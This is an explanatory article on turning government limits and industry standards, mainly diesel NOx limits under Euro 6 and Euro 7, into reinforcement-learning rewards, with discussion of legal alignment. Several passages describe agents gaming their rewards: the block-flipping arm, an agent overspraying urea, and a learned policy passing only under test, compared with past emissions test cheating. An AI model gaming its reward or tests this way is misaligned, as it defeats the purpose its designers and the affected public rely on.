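# Using government limits and industry standards as reinforcement-learning rewards

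## What it means to reward an agent for meeting an official standard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a score called the reward. Engineers have used it to control diesel engines and electric motors, and AI companies use it to tune chatbots. Whoever sets up the training chooses what the reward measures, and the agent will pursue that measure even if it was a poor choice. The measure can come from an official standard, which is a requirement set by a government, a regulator or a recognised standards body, such as a cap on exhaust emissions. Those bodies mostly write their standards to judge finished products, so training an agent on one puts it to a different use.

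### Agent, policy, reward and return

A controller for a diesel engine reads the engine's *state* several times a second. The state might include engine speed, pedal position and coolant temperature. The controller then takes an *action*, which here means choosing when fuel enters the cylinder. Later injection reduces emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm health. But it can also increase fuel consumption and particulate emissions, as DieselNet's *Fuel Injection for Clean Diesel Engines* points out. Engineers have worked on this trade-off without a learning agent. *Offline and Real-Time Optimization of EGR Rate and Injection Timing* describes a method that minimises a single target function to reduce both fuel consumption and NOx.

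The rule that turns a state into an action is the *policy*, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. After each action the engine, or a simulation of it, moves to a new state, and a formula that the designer wrote produces the reward for that step. Training does not chase the reward of a single step, though. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent calibrate the control unit of a diesel car, and they give the usual definition of what training maximises. It is the expected value of the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards in one run:

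$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\tau$ is the record of the whole run, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more than it may seem to. Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, trained a diesel controller with steps of 0.2 seconds and a discount factor of 0.9. At those settings, the penalty for a gram of NOx emitted one second from now counts 59% as much as the penalty for a gram emitted now, and the penalty for a gram emitted in ten seconds counts about 0.5% as much.

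Clean air appears nowhere in this procedure unless some part of $r_t$ measures it.

### The reward as a weighted sum

Some rewards have one term. *Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024) gives the example of an electric motor whose reward is the negative square of its speed error. Most practical tasks need more. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a reward for driving might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must put a number on each and then combine them all into one number. The common way is to multiply each metric by a weight and add up the results. For the diesel controller that gives

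$$r_t = -\left(w_{\text{fuel}} \cdot m_{\text{fuel}} + w_{\text{NOx}} \cdot m_{\text{NOx}}\right)$$

where each $m$ is a mass in grams, fuel burned or NOx emitted during the step, and the minus sign is there because less of either is better.

The weights express someone's opinion of how much extra fuel is worth burning to avoid a gram of NOx. In an invented example, early injection burns 0.20 grams of fuel in a step and emits 2 milligrams of NOx, while late injection burns 0.21 grams and emits 1 milligram. With a fuel weight of 1 and a NOx weight of 100, early injection scores −0.40 and late injection scores −0.31, so the agent learns to inject late. If the NOx weight is lowered to 5 for the same engine, the scores become −0.210 and −0.215, and the agent learns to inject early. The preference switches at a NOx weight of 10.

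Published rewards look much like this. Picerno and colleagues penalised NOx, soot, shortfalls in boost pressure (the pressure of the air from the turbocharger), unsafe valve movements and outright failures. In simulation, the penalty was 0.14 per gram of NOx and about ten times as much, 1.42, per gram of soot. They reached these weights by repeated tuning. When they moved a trained agent from a fully simulated setup to one with a real control unit and real valves, it produced 23% less NOx than the production controller but 30% more soot, and they had to retune the NOx weight.

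Kampmeier and colleagues used a reward that penalised NOx, soot and boost-pressure error. Their best agent scored −570.6, against −574.9 for the manufacturer's calibration. It emitted less NOx and slightly more soot, but scored higher because it gained more on NOx and boost pressure than it lost on soot. The engine is cleaner by this formula, but whether it is cleaner for people breathing the exhaust depends on whether the engineers, who set the weights by hand, chose them well.

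Omissions from a reward also matter. Neither of these two rewards has a fuel term, so nothing in training would have kept fuel consumption from rising. Consumption stayed level in one study and fell a little in the other. *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control* (2025) describes the opposite problem in a hybrid tractor, whose designers first rewarded the agent only for saving fuel. The agent did save fuel, but it often ran a 275-kilowatt engine below 60 kilowatts, where efficiency was only 20–25%. The designers then rewrote the reward to favour the range in which the engine reaches 42–44% efficiency.

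### Where the metrics come from

Every metric in such a sum has a source, even if nobody wrote it down. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for documenting these choices, in which designers state where their criteria came from. Its examples of sources are government agencies, precedent in the field, code repositories and toy environments.

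Precedent is the most visible influence on the choice of reward. For vehicles that draw on more than one power source, the review *Progress and summary of reinforcement learning on energy management of MPS-EV* (2022) found that the most widely used reward combines fuel consumption with the change in battery charge. A newcomer to that field will probably start with this reward because it makes results comparable with other studies. Existing code also influences the choice. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) presents software with four ready-made rewards, all weighted sums of the gaps between actual and desired values, so the user only has to pick one and set the weights.

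Toy environments are simplified simulations that researchers build to compare methods, and they usually come with quantities to optimise. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one such environment, a simulated plant called the Industrial Benchmark. Its reward penalises control error, consumption and fatigue with weights of 1.0, 0.005 and 0.005, which the researchers found by tuning. That is fine for a benchmark, but a factory owner would want to know why fatigue should count for so little.

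When no formula can define the reward, it usually comes from human ratings. People score or compare the agent's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the prediction becomes the reward. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In practice, designers often settle on a reward by trial and error, without drawing on any outside source. Knox and colleagues wrote to the teams behind published work on self-driving agents, and all eight that described their process had followed roughly the same steps. They wrote the reward as a linear sum, trained an agent, looked at its driving, and adjusted the weights or terms until the result seemed satisfactory. An official standard at least offers a number that other people have debated, but it is only one possible source for a reward, and a designer may have good reasons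 to prefer another.

### The parts of an official standard

A standard that looks like a single number usually has four parts. The American law on car exhaust, in the United States Code's *Emission Standards for Moving Sources* (2023), is an example. Its *purpose* is to control air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The *measured quantity* is the mass of NOx per vehicle mile. The *limit* for cars from model year 1981 was 1.0 gram per mile, which later rules have tightened. Those clauses leave out the *test protocol*, meaning the instruments, driving conditions, duration and calculation that produce the figure. Congress left the measurement techniques to the regulator.

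The limit means little without the test protocol, because a car's grams per mile depend on how fast it goes, how hard it accelerates and how cold the engine is. The same car can be above or below 1.0 depending on the drive chosen for the test. The measured quantity also matters. For heavy trucks from model year 1998, the same law capped NOx at 4.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour, which is a mass per unit of work done by the engine. An agent could cut grams per mile by having the engine do less work, without changing grams per horsepower-hour.

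A designer can also borrow only some parts of a standard, as both diesel projects above did. They penalised the mass of NOx, which regulators measure, and trained on stretches of the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Cycle, the second-by-second speed profile used in European approval tests. They did not use the legal limit, so each gram of NOx carried the same penalty whether the car was far below the limit or far above it.

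### Statutes, regulations, certification tests and voluntary standards

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. The American exhaust law, part of the Clean Air Act, is a statute that sets some limits and requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to set others.

In the United States, a *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency writes under a statute's authority. In the European Union, the word means legislation that applies directly in every member state, such as Regulation (EU) 2024/1257, the Euro 7 rules for vehicles. These rules took effect on 29 November 2026 (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). They set the first legal limits on particles from brakes and tyres and a minimum for how well electric-car batteries keep their capacity (The Portugal Brief, *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles*, 2026).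 For now they bind only newly approved models.

A *certification test* checks whether a product meets the rules before anyone may sell it. Under the Clean Air Act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a new vehicle or engine, or has someone else test it, and issues a certificate of conformity valid for at most a year. Selling without a certificate is itself an offence. The EPA accused the truck maker Navistar of selling 7,749 diesel engines that lacked a certificate and failed the 2010 standards.

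A *voluntary consensus standard* comes from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and has no legal force of its own. One example is ISO 8178, which specifies how to measure exhaust from engines in machines other than road vehicles. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reserves the term for standards from bodies that have an open process, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The circular also directs federal agencies to use such standards in place of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A voluntary standard can become compulsory once an agency writes it into a regulation.

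### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Grams of NOx are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people ultimately care about, which is harm to their lungs. Rewards contain many proxies, often for practical reasons. For example, Picerno and colleagues used boost-pressure error as a proxy for the engine's pulling power because it was the only indicator available on both of their test platforms.

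A proxy is useful as long as it tracks the goal it stands for. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The proxy tracked the goal for the behaviour people had already seen, but a strong optimiser searches for new behaviour, where that link may not hold.

When an agent finds behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving the purpose, the result is *reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. A weaker learning algorithm might have missed this trick, which is why Krakovna and colleagues expect precise rewards to matter more as algorithms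 improve. Knox and colleagues fairly object that both names imply the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

An official standard has public authority and a measurement method that laboratories have already tried out, both of which a home-made reward usually lacks. But its test is public and fixed, and passing it is worth a lot of money. Diesel makers exploited such tests long before anyone proposed training an agent on an emissions limit. In 1998 seven manufacturers settled with the EPA over 1.3 million truck engines that passed the official test but turned off their emission controls on the highway, where they emitted up to three times the NOx. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving, and that the extra NOx came from a fuel-saving mode the engines used at highway speed. From model year 2009 onwards,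 Volkswagen made about 590,000 diesels with test-cheating software, by the EPA's count.

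## Deciding whether an official standard is a legitimate source for a reward

The owner of a diesel car and the people who breathe its exhaust might disagree about how to weigh fuel against NOx, but usually an engineer sets the weights without asking either. Gilbert and colleagues write that, for many systems, reward design "amounts to a political decision". They are referring to how a system can change its surroundings once people use it. Navigation software, for example, contributed to congestion on suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, by recommending a short cut that could not carry the traffic. Drivers had a faster route, at least at first, but residents had to live with the extra traffic.

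*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, an earlier white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), makes a similar point about public policy, arguing that cities and social media contain competing interests that someone has to reconcile on more than technical grounds. This does not apply to every reward. A motor controller rewarded for holding a steady speed affects hardly anyone outside the factory, so its designer only has to satisfy the customer. Where a reward comes from matters more when the agent can shift burdens onto people who had no part in choosing it.

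An official standard is an appealing basis for a reward because a public body has already debated the number. But a designer who calls a number "the official limit" might mean that it came from an accountable procedure, or that it summarizes evidence about health, safety or engineering. They might also mean that outsiders can repeat the measurement, that rival systems are judged by the same measure, or that they could defend the choice to a court or the public. A standard can support one of these claims well and another poorly.

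### Did the limit come from an accountable procedure?

When an American agency sets a limit, it normally publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and gives reasons for the final rule. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court, where its legality depends partly on those reasons. This process compares well with the trial and error used to set most rewards.

*Law Informs Code*, by the legal scholar John Nay (2022), is the fullest early case for using law in this way. It starts from the problem that nobody can write down the value of every action in every situation an AI system might meet, so developers need a source of values from which the system can generalise. They could use surveys, people's labels of situations as ethical or unethical, their own beliefs, or moral philosophy. Nay prefers democratically made law because, of all these sources, only law has already had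 a whole society's views combined by an institution with recognised authority.

He gives six reasons for preferring law to philosophical ethics as the main framework:

- No ethical theory is precise enough to build from.
- Ethical theories have had little testing outside universities, while courts test laws against real disputes.
- Ethics has no settled precedent.
- No institution can bring people to accept one theory, whereas most people in a democracy accept the authority of its laws.
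- No agreed procedure exists for revising an ethical theory, while legislatures amend laws all the time.
- Companies fear liability, so they have a commercial motive to build AI that obeys the law and often lack one to build AI that is moral.

Much of this carries over to a numerical limit. A cap on NOx is precise, a legislature can change it, and people who dislike it can complain to their representatives. But for an engine controller, the realistic alternatives to the law are an engineer's own weights, a survey of people who live near busy roads, or an epidemiologist's estimate of the harm per gram, rather than moral philosophy. The legal limit has more authority than the epidemiologist's estimate, but it may well be based on worse information. Nay also wants AI systems to learn from a large body of statutes, court decisions and methods of interpretation, and a designer who copies one number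 from one regulation leaves out most of that.

Since then a research field called *legal alignment* has grown up around the idea. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes three approaches. Developers can make AI systems comply with the content of legal rules, teach them legal methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. Rewarding an agent for meeting an emissions limit is an example of the first. The paper's main argument is also about procedure. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on draft rules and sit on juries, whereas AI companies mostly write the specifications for their own systems with little public input.

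Kolt and colleagues limit this argument to democracies under the rule of law and to legal institutions that are working properly. A designer should therefore look up how a particular standard came about, because official status alone does not make it legitimate.

Critics doubt that law represents society well enough to support this argument. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examined a related proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their users. Hernandez Delgado finds the legal side workable. But laws can lag behind social change, carry the biases of dominant groups, and conflict with the laws of other countries, so they are an unreliable stand-in for what a society values.

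Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held power, but argues that legislators lose their jobs if they misjudge public opinion, which makes a statute something like a well-informed poll. This argument works better for statutes than for technical standards, because the engineers on a committee that drafts an exhaust test do not stand for election, and few voters know the committee exists. The legitimacy of such a standard has to come from the procedure used to write it, such as the one that the White House circular on voluntary standards requires.

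Even a good procedure for setting a standard covers only the question people debated. Those who commented on a NOx cap were considering which vehicles a company may sell, not whether software should minimize NOx while fuel use and soot increase.

### What evidence does the number contain?

Regulation often contains knowledge that a designer would struggle to assemble alone. Nay points out that a ban on using a phone while driving reflects lawmakers' beliefs about the risk of accidents, and that experts usually fill in the details of such rules. He also notes that some laws carry no information about risk or value. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. An agent should comply with this kind of convention, but the convention provides nothing to maximise.

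Limits that look alike can also rest on different evidence. The US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set outdoor air standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it does so. For heavy-truck exhaust, the Act directs the agency to require the greatest reduction that available technology can achieve, taking cost, energy and safety into account. The outdoor limit for nitrogen dioxide is therefore a judgement about health, while the truck limit is largely a judgement about what manufacturers could build by a certain year at a tolerable price.

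A designer who reads the truck limit as a threshold of harm will draw the wrong conclusions, because emissions just below the limit may still be harmful and the limit goes out of date as technology improves.

### Can others repeat the measurement and compare the results?

Rewards that researchers design themselves are often hard even to reconstruct. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications on self-driving agents to see whether each one fully described its reward, its discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Only one did, so they had to write to the researchers about the other nine. A standard with a written test protocol is far better in this respect, because a second laboratory can run the test and an auditor can find mistakes.

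However, this advantage comes from the protocol, which training rarely follows. A laboratory measures exhaust over a whole test with calibrated instruments, while a learning agent needs a reward several times a second and gets it from a simulation or an ordinary sensor. Unless the designer has shown that the two measurements agree, citing the standard does not make the reward reliable. The documentation template by Gilbert and colleagues includes a question about the conditions under which the measurements behind the reward are valid.

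Results can also fail to be comparable, even when a regulator requires every company to report the same measure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode switches off or the human safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues explain that critics object to the measure because it doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which software version was running, or how serious an accident the safety driver prevented.

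Miles per disengagement also depends on how cautious the safety driver is. Suppose a cautious driver supervises a car for 10,000 miles, takes over 20 times and has no collision. A relaxed driver supervises an identical car over the same distance, takes over 5 times and has one collision. The first car averages 500 miles per disengagement and the second averages 2,000, so the car that crashed looks four times better. Knox and colleagues suggest considering miles per collision as well, which gives a somewhat clearer picture.

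Laboratory tests avoid much of this trouble because every product faces the same conditions.

### Could the designer defend the choice?

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit the choices behind a reward and contest them in court. They also hope that public authorities will certify people who design algorithms for safety-critical uses, as they do civil engineers. An engineer would then be better able to defend a reward by citing a published standard than by saying only that the weights looked right in simulation.

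An official standard helps the designer explain the choice of reward, but using one does not remove the designer's responsibility for that choice. In American negligence law, compliance with a statute counts as evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. Kolt and colleagues likewise state that building a system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user. The regulator only set a limit. Someone on the project decided to make it a training signal, gave it a weight and left other things out, and that person is responsible for those decisions.

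Nay counts the commercial motive in favour of law, but that motive can also give a company that mainly wants legal cover a reason to pick the most lenient standard it can plausibly cite. If several standards could apply, a reviewer should ask why the designer chose this one.

### Industry influence and paywalls

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Technical standards are especially vulnerable because manufacturers can pay engineers to attend years of committee meetings, which residents near a motorway can't afford to do. If the committee sets a limit that existing products already meet, an agent trained on that limit will learn to do what the industry already does.

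A company's own reward is even more open to bias, because an interested party wrote it alone. Official procedures at least leave records, such as membership lists, comments and earlier drafts, from which a reviewer can judge how one-sided the process was. This only partly answers the concern about capture, because outsiders who distrust a metric that a company invented for itself may trust the same metric once a regulator has adopted it. If the reviewer finds signs of capture in the records, the designer can use the standard's measurement method with a stricter value, or look for another source.

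In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe a version of capture that starts with the learning system. Their example is Tesla's decision to use only cameras for its Autopilot software, which simplified the engineering. If a system like that came to dominate the roads, its sensors would effectively determine which signals matter in traffic, and public agencies might feel pressure to redesign roads to suit it. Something similar could happen to a standard, because a company whose agents score well on an official metric has a reason to lobby against changing it, even after others notice what it misses.

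Many standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and sell them, so people affected by a standard may have to pay to read it. This weakens the claims that the standard came from an accountable procedure and that the designer can publicly defend using it as a reward.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* that *harmonised standards* form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. European bodies draft these standards at the European Commission's request, and a product that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding EU requirements. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four of these standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, and a lower court agreed with it. The Court of Justice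 overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal.

The case was about access to documents, and the Court did not abolish copyright in standards. Its reasoning also does not automatically extend to a voluntary ISO standard with no such role in EU law. In the United States, a federal appeals court reached a partly similar result in 2023 on different grounds. It held that Public.Resource.Org's free, non-commercial posting of standards that governments had written into law was fair use.

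A designer who relies on a paywalled standard can usually describe the measured quantity, the limit and the calculation in plain words, and arrange for reviewers to read the full text. If reviewers cannot read it, the standard is a poor choice for a reward that affects the public.

### Different countries and missing people

Limits vary from place to place, and it is not always obvious which place's limits apply. Kolt and colleagues note that for an AI system, the relevant place could be where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They add that it is unclear who should decide. The answer is fairly easy for an engine, which releases its exhaust in a particular place, but harder for a chatbot, whose developer, user and victim might be in three different countries.

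Knox and colleagues suggest including the local context in what the agent observes, so that one agent learns to behave differently in different regions. This works for some systems. For driving, it would require encoding traffic laws and penalties region by region, which they count as a difficulty in its own right. The designer could instead adopt the strictest limit everywhere, but "strictest" has no clear meaning when one country limits grams per kilometre and another limits grams per unit of engine work.

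Kolt and colleagues are firm that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They find milder cases harder, such as a tax law that mostly harms a minority with little political power. AI systems that choose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, so one response is to rely on international human rights. A designer who is only choosing a reward has an easier task, because leaving a bad rule out of the reward doesn't break the law, and the rule still applies to the product.

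Decent standards also leave things out. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that they want a reward for driving to cover. Official measures such as miles per disengagement or miles per fatality each include only two of these, the distance travelled and a count of one kind of bad event. None of these measures includes a passenger's fear, the cost of fuel or the effect on cyclists. Standards can also leave out the views of some social groups. Nay accepts that legal data contain racial, gender and economic biases, and proposes giving less weight to some laws that fail to express the views of historically marginalised groups, but he leaves the method to future research.

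No other source covers everything either, but an omission does more damage in a reward than in a sales permit. If a manufacturer meets the NOx limit with engines that use too much fuel, its customers will complain. An agent in training gets no such complaints, so the designer has to cover what the standard omits with other reward terms, constraints or monitoring.

### Rules that rely on human judgement

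Legislators write rules for people, who have limited speed and attention, fear punishment and can usually tell when a rule does not fit the situation. Legislators also expect some people to get away with breaking the rules. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law. It could disrupt practices that the public and even lawmakers accept, such as speeding to get someone to hospital. Machines can also do harm within the rules, because an action that is harmless when one person does it may be damaging when thousands of agents do it at high speed.

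Punishment is also hard to turn into a reward. Knox and colleagues considered how to express "obeying the law" as a number and found no obvious way to convert between fines, hours lost in court and time in prison. Adding up these penalties would also miss the burden on other people, including the police. If the reward includes a fine, an agent will break the rule whenever it gains more than the fine takes away, without the shame or fear of a criminal record that stops most people.

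*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". A human driver knows a traffic rule and has some idea of its purpose, but an agent trained on the rule has only the formula that the designer made from it.

Hernandez Delgado presents this as a dilemma. If an AI system follows the letter of the law, it may find the nearest strategy that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. To follow the spirit, it has to work out the purpose, which takes moral and social judgement. Law was supposed to help developers avoid that difficulty.

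Kolt and colleagues reply that lawyers have long experience with this problem. Courts use precedent and rules of interpretation to connect a text to its purpose, and AI systems might learn to reason in similar ways, or even to treat the law as a guide to conduct instead of a list of penalties. This is a serious reply for language models, which can read and discuss a rule. It does not help with an engine controller, because the designer has to work out the rule's purpose beforehand and build it into the reward. That is manageable when the operating conditions are familiar, but the controller cannot consult the purpose in a situation the designer did not foresee.

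Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that legislatures and courts update the law, although they admit that it often lags behind technology. *Superintelligence and Law*, by contrast, calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. Reward designers face a simpler version of this problem, because an agent trained on last year's limit will keep pursuing it until someone retrains the agent.

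### Authority to forbid and authority to define what is good

Most limits forbid something. A regulator of exhaust emissions can stop a company from selling a car that emits too much, but it leaves everything below the limit to the manufacturer and the buyer. A reward, by contrast, ranks every possible behaviour, including the legal ones. A designer who turns a limit into a quantity to maximise is therefore ranking legal choices, which the regulator never claimed the authority to do.

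A legitimate limit can produce an absurd reward if an agent earns more for staying further from the limit. Air traffic controllers, for example, must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, often five nautical miles when they are using radar between airports. If an agent earned more reward for every extra mile of separation, its best policy would be to leave most of the aircraft on the ground. Likewise, a car rewarded for staying as far as possible below the speed limit would do best by not moving.

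The mistake is harder to see with emissions, because less pollution does seem better at any level. Suppose the limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. One controller emits 60, and another emits 40 but burns 4% more fuel. Both are legal, so the limit is no reason to prefer either. The second controller may still be better, but to show that, the designer needs evidence about the health effects of the 20-milligram difference and the costs of the extra fuel, and has to present the conclusion as the project's own judgement.

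Even strong supporters of using law in AI claim only a limited role for it. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Nay writes that public law guides AI more through prohibitions than through positive instructions, and that it is unclear how far the law can determine which goals an AI system should pursue for society. A designer should therefore not cite a legal limit as if it were an official goal.

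Something has to fill the rest of the reward, and a metric with a public origin is often better than a privately invented one. But its legitimacy then comes from a sound measurement method and good evidence of harm, and the regulator's power to forbid adds nothing to it. It is therefore reasonable to reward the regulated quantity without the legal limit, as both diesel projects did, provided that nobody describes the result as the government's definition of a good engine.

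Some official schemes do rank what they permit. The European Union's energy labels, for example, grade appliances from A to G, so a reward designer can fairly say that a public body considers an A better than a C. But the grade covers energy use under a particular test, so a washing machine that earned an A by leaving clothes dirty would still be a bad machine.

### Questions to ask about a source

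A designer can accept a standard unchanged if the answers to these questions are satisfactory, though most standards will need some adaptation. Problems with access or measurement are the most likely reasons to reject a standard outright.

1. Who set the limit, and could the people who bear the costs object? If only the industry had a say, use a stricter value or find another source.
2. Does the limit reflect evidence of harm, the technology of its time, or a convention? Only evidence of harm supports a reward for going beyond it.
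3. Can reviewers read the whole standard, and does the signal used in training agree with the official measurement?
4. Does the standard apply where the agent will operate, and to the people it will affect?
5. What does the standard leave out that the agent could sacrifice?
6. Does the rule depend on human judgement or fear of punishment? If so, the designer has to supply whatever the agent lacks, or leave the decision to a person.
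7. Does the standard only forbid, or does it also rank what it allows? If it only forbids, treat it as a boundary, and justify any reward for going further on other grounds.

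## Reading the standard: what is measured, how, and under what conditions

A designer who has accepted a standard as a source still has to work out what it requires, and the headline number is only part of that. Before writing any code, the designer should find eight things in the text and note the clause that contains each one:

1. The quantity and its unit.
2. The point of measurement, such as the tailpipe.
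3. The limit.
4. The averaging period, meaning the time or distance over which testers average the quantity before comparing it with the limit.
5. The test conditions, such as temperature, speed and load.
6. The instrument tolerance, meaning how much measurement error the rules allow for.
7. The exemptions.
8. The anti-circumvention clauses, which forbid designs that perform well only under test.

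One document rarely contains all eight entries. A law may set the limit and leave the rest to an annex, a later implementing act or a United Nations regulation. If an entry is still blank, the missing information is probably in another document.

### The European NOx limit for diesel cars

The European Union has limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre since September 2014, when the Euro 6 rules began to apply to newly approved models. The limit for petrol cars is 60. Euro 7 keeps these and all other Euro 6 tailpipe limits for cars and vans, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2024).

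The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), the Euro 7 law, defines NOx as nitric oxide plus nitrogen dioxide and sets the point of measurement at the tailpipe. An agent that controls fuel injection may only have a reading of the NOx leaving the cylinders. The two quantities differ because a catalyst between the cylinders and the tailpipe can remove most of the NOx when hot but very little when cold.

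The definition of NOx also leaves out nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Euro 7 limits nitrous oxide and ammonia from lorries and buses, but not from cars. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by spraying a urea solution into it, which releases ammonia that reacts with the NOx. If an agent controlled the spray and its reward covered only NOx, it could learn to spray too much, and the surplus ammonia would leave the tailpipe without affecting the reward.

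The laboratory test sets the averaging period. The car runs on rollers at 23 °C, starting with a cold engine, and follows the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Cycle (WLTC), which lasts 1,800 seconds and covers a little over 23 kilometres in four phases, from slow town traffic to about 130 km/h. Testers divide the total mass of NOx by the distance, so the limit allows about 1.86 grams over the half-hour. No second or phase has its own limit. A car could emit one gram in the first two minutes, while the catalyst is cold, and still pass if it emitted less than 0.86 grams during the rest of the drive.

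Since September 2017, newly approved models have also had to pass a test on public roads. Europe added it because many diesels that passed in the laboratory emitted several times the limit in normal driving. A portable analyser measures the exhaust during a trip of 90 to 120 minutes through town, countryside and motorway. Under Euro 6, emissions must comply over both the whole trip and the urban part. Regulators multiply the limit by a *conformity factor* before comparing it with the road result. The factor started at 2.1, mainly to give manufacturers time to adapt. Later values allow for the extra error of portable instruments.

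The same 80 milligrams therefore leads to several different numbers:

| Situation | Multiplier | NOx (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| WLTC in the laboratory | 1 | 80 |
| Road test, models approved from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Road test, models approved from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Road test, models approved from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| Euro 7 car late in its life | 1.2 | 96 |
| Excess that a Euro 7 on-board monitor must be able to detect | 2.5 | 200 |

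The road figure of 88 milligrams includes an extra 8 in case the analyser reads too high. A simulated car has no analyser, so a designer who picks 88 because it is the current figure has misread it.

Euro 7 sets the conformity factor at 1.0 for lorries and buses but gives no value for cars, whose road test it leaves to UN Regulation No 168. That regulation also contains a divisor for emissions measured in unusually cold, hot or high places. Under the European road-test rules the divisor is 1.6, so a reading of 120 milligrams on a freezing day counts as 75. A designer may have good reason to leave the divisor out of a simulated winter drive, but should know that doing so makes the test stricter than the law.

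### What Euro 7 changes

The Euro 7 rules so far apply only to newly approved models, but will apply to every new car from 29 November 2027. Their tables of limits are almost the same as those in Euro 6, and most of the changes are in the other entries on the list.

Particle emissions are a good example. Euro 7 keeps the Euro 6 limit of 600 billion particles per kilometre. But Euro 6 counted particles down to 23 nanometres across, and Euro 7 counts them down to 10, as ICCT points out. An engine can therefore fail a limit it used to meet, without any change in its exhaust. Euro 7 also applies particle limits to petrol engines with indirect injection, which were previously exempt.

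Under Euro 6, authorities checked cars in use for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres. Euro 7 now requires cars to comply for eight years or 160,000 kilometres, whichever comes first. After that, the limits for gases rise by 20% until the car reaches ten years or 200,000 kilometres. An agent trained only on a simulated new engine does not learn how its settings will perform with a worn catalyst.

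Each car must also monitor its own NOx and particulate emissions, but the law requires the monitor to detect emissions only once they reach 2.5 times the limit. A car emitting 150 milligrams of NOx per kilometre is breaking the law, but its monitor is not required to detect the excess. A designer who wants to use such a sensor in a reward has to find out how accurate it is near the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

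The main exemption is for manufacturers with fewer than 10,000 new cars registered in the EU each year. They can replace the approval tests for pollutants with declarations of compliance, and their cars have until July 2030 to meet the new rules. The exemption reduces paperwork for small firms and isn't based on how much harm their exhaust does, so it doesn't justify training an agent on a weaker target.

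The anti-circumvention clause bans "manipulation devices" and "manipulation strategies". Either term covers anything that falsifies sensor data or makes a vehicle appear compliant under test when it does not comply in ordinary driving. The definitions describe results without mentioning intent, so a learned control policy could qualify even if nobody at the company planned it. The preamble also calls for a broad interpretation.

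### How closely published rewards follow the standards they cite

A paper that cites a standard may measure the same quantity by the same test protocol, measure that quantity by a different protocol, or take little from the standard beyond its name.

Following both the official quantity and the official protocol is demanding. For the NOx limit, the agent would have to drive the whole WLTC from a cold start and receive a reward at the end based on grams of NOx per kilometre. The two diesel projects described earlier used the official quantity under a different protocol, with a reward at every step. Rewarding every step is reasonable for training, because an agent can learn very little from one reward per half-hour about which of its actions helped.

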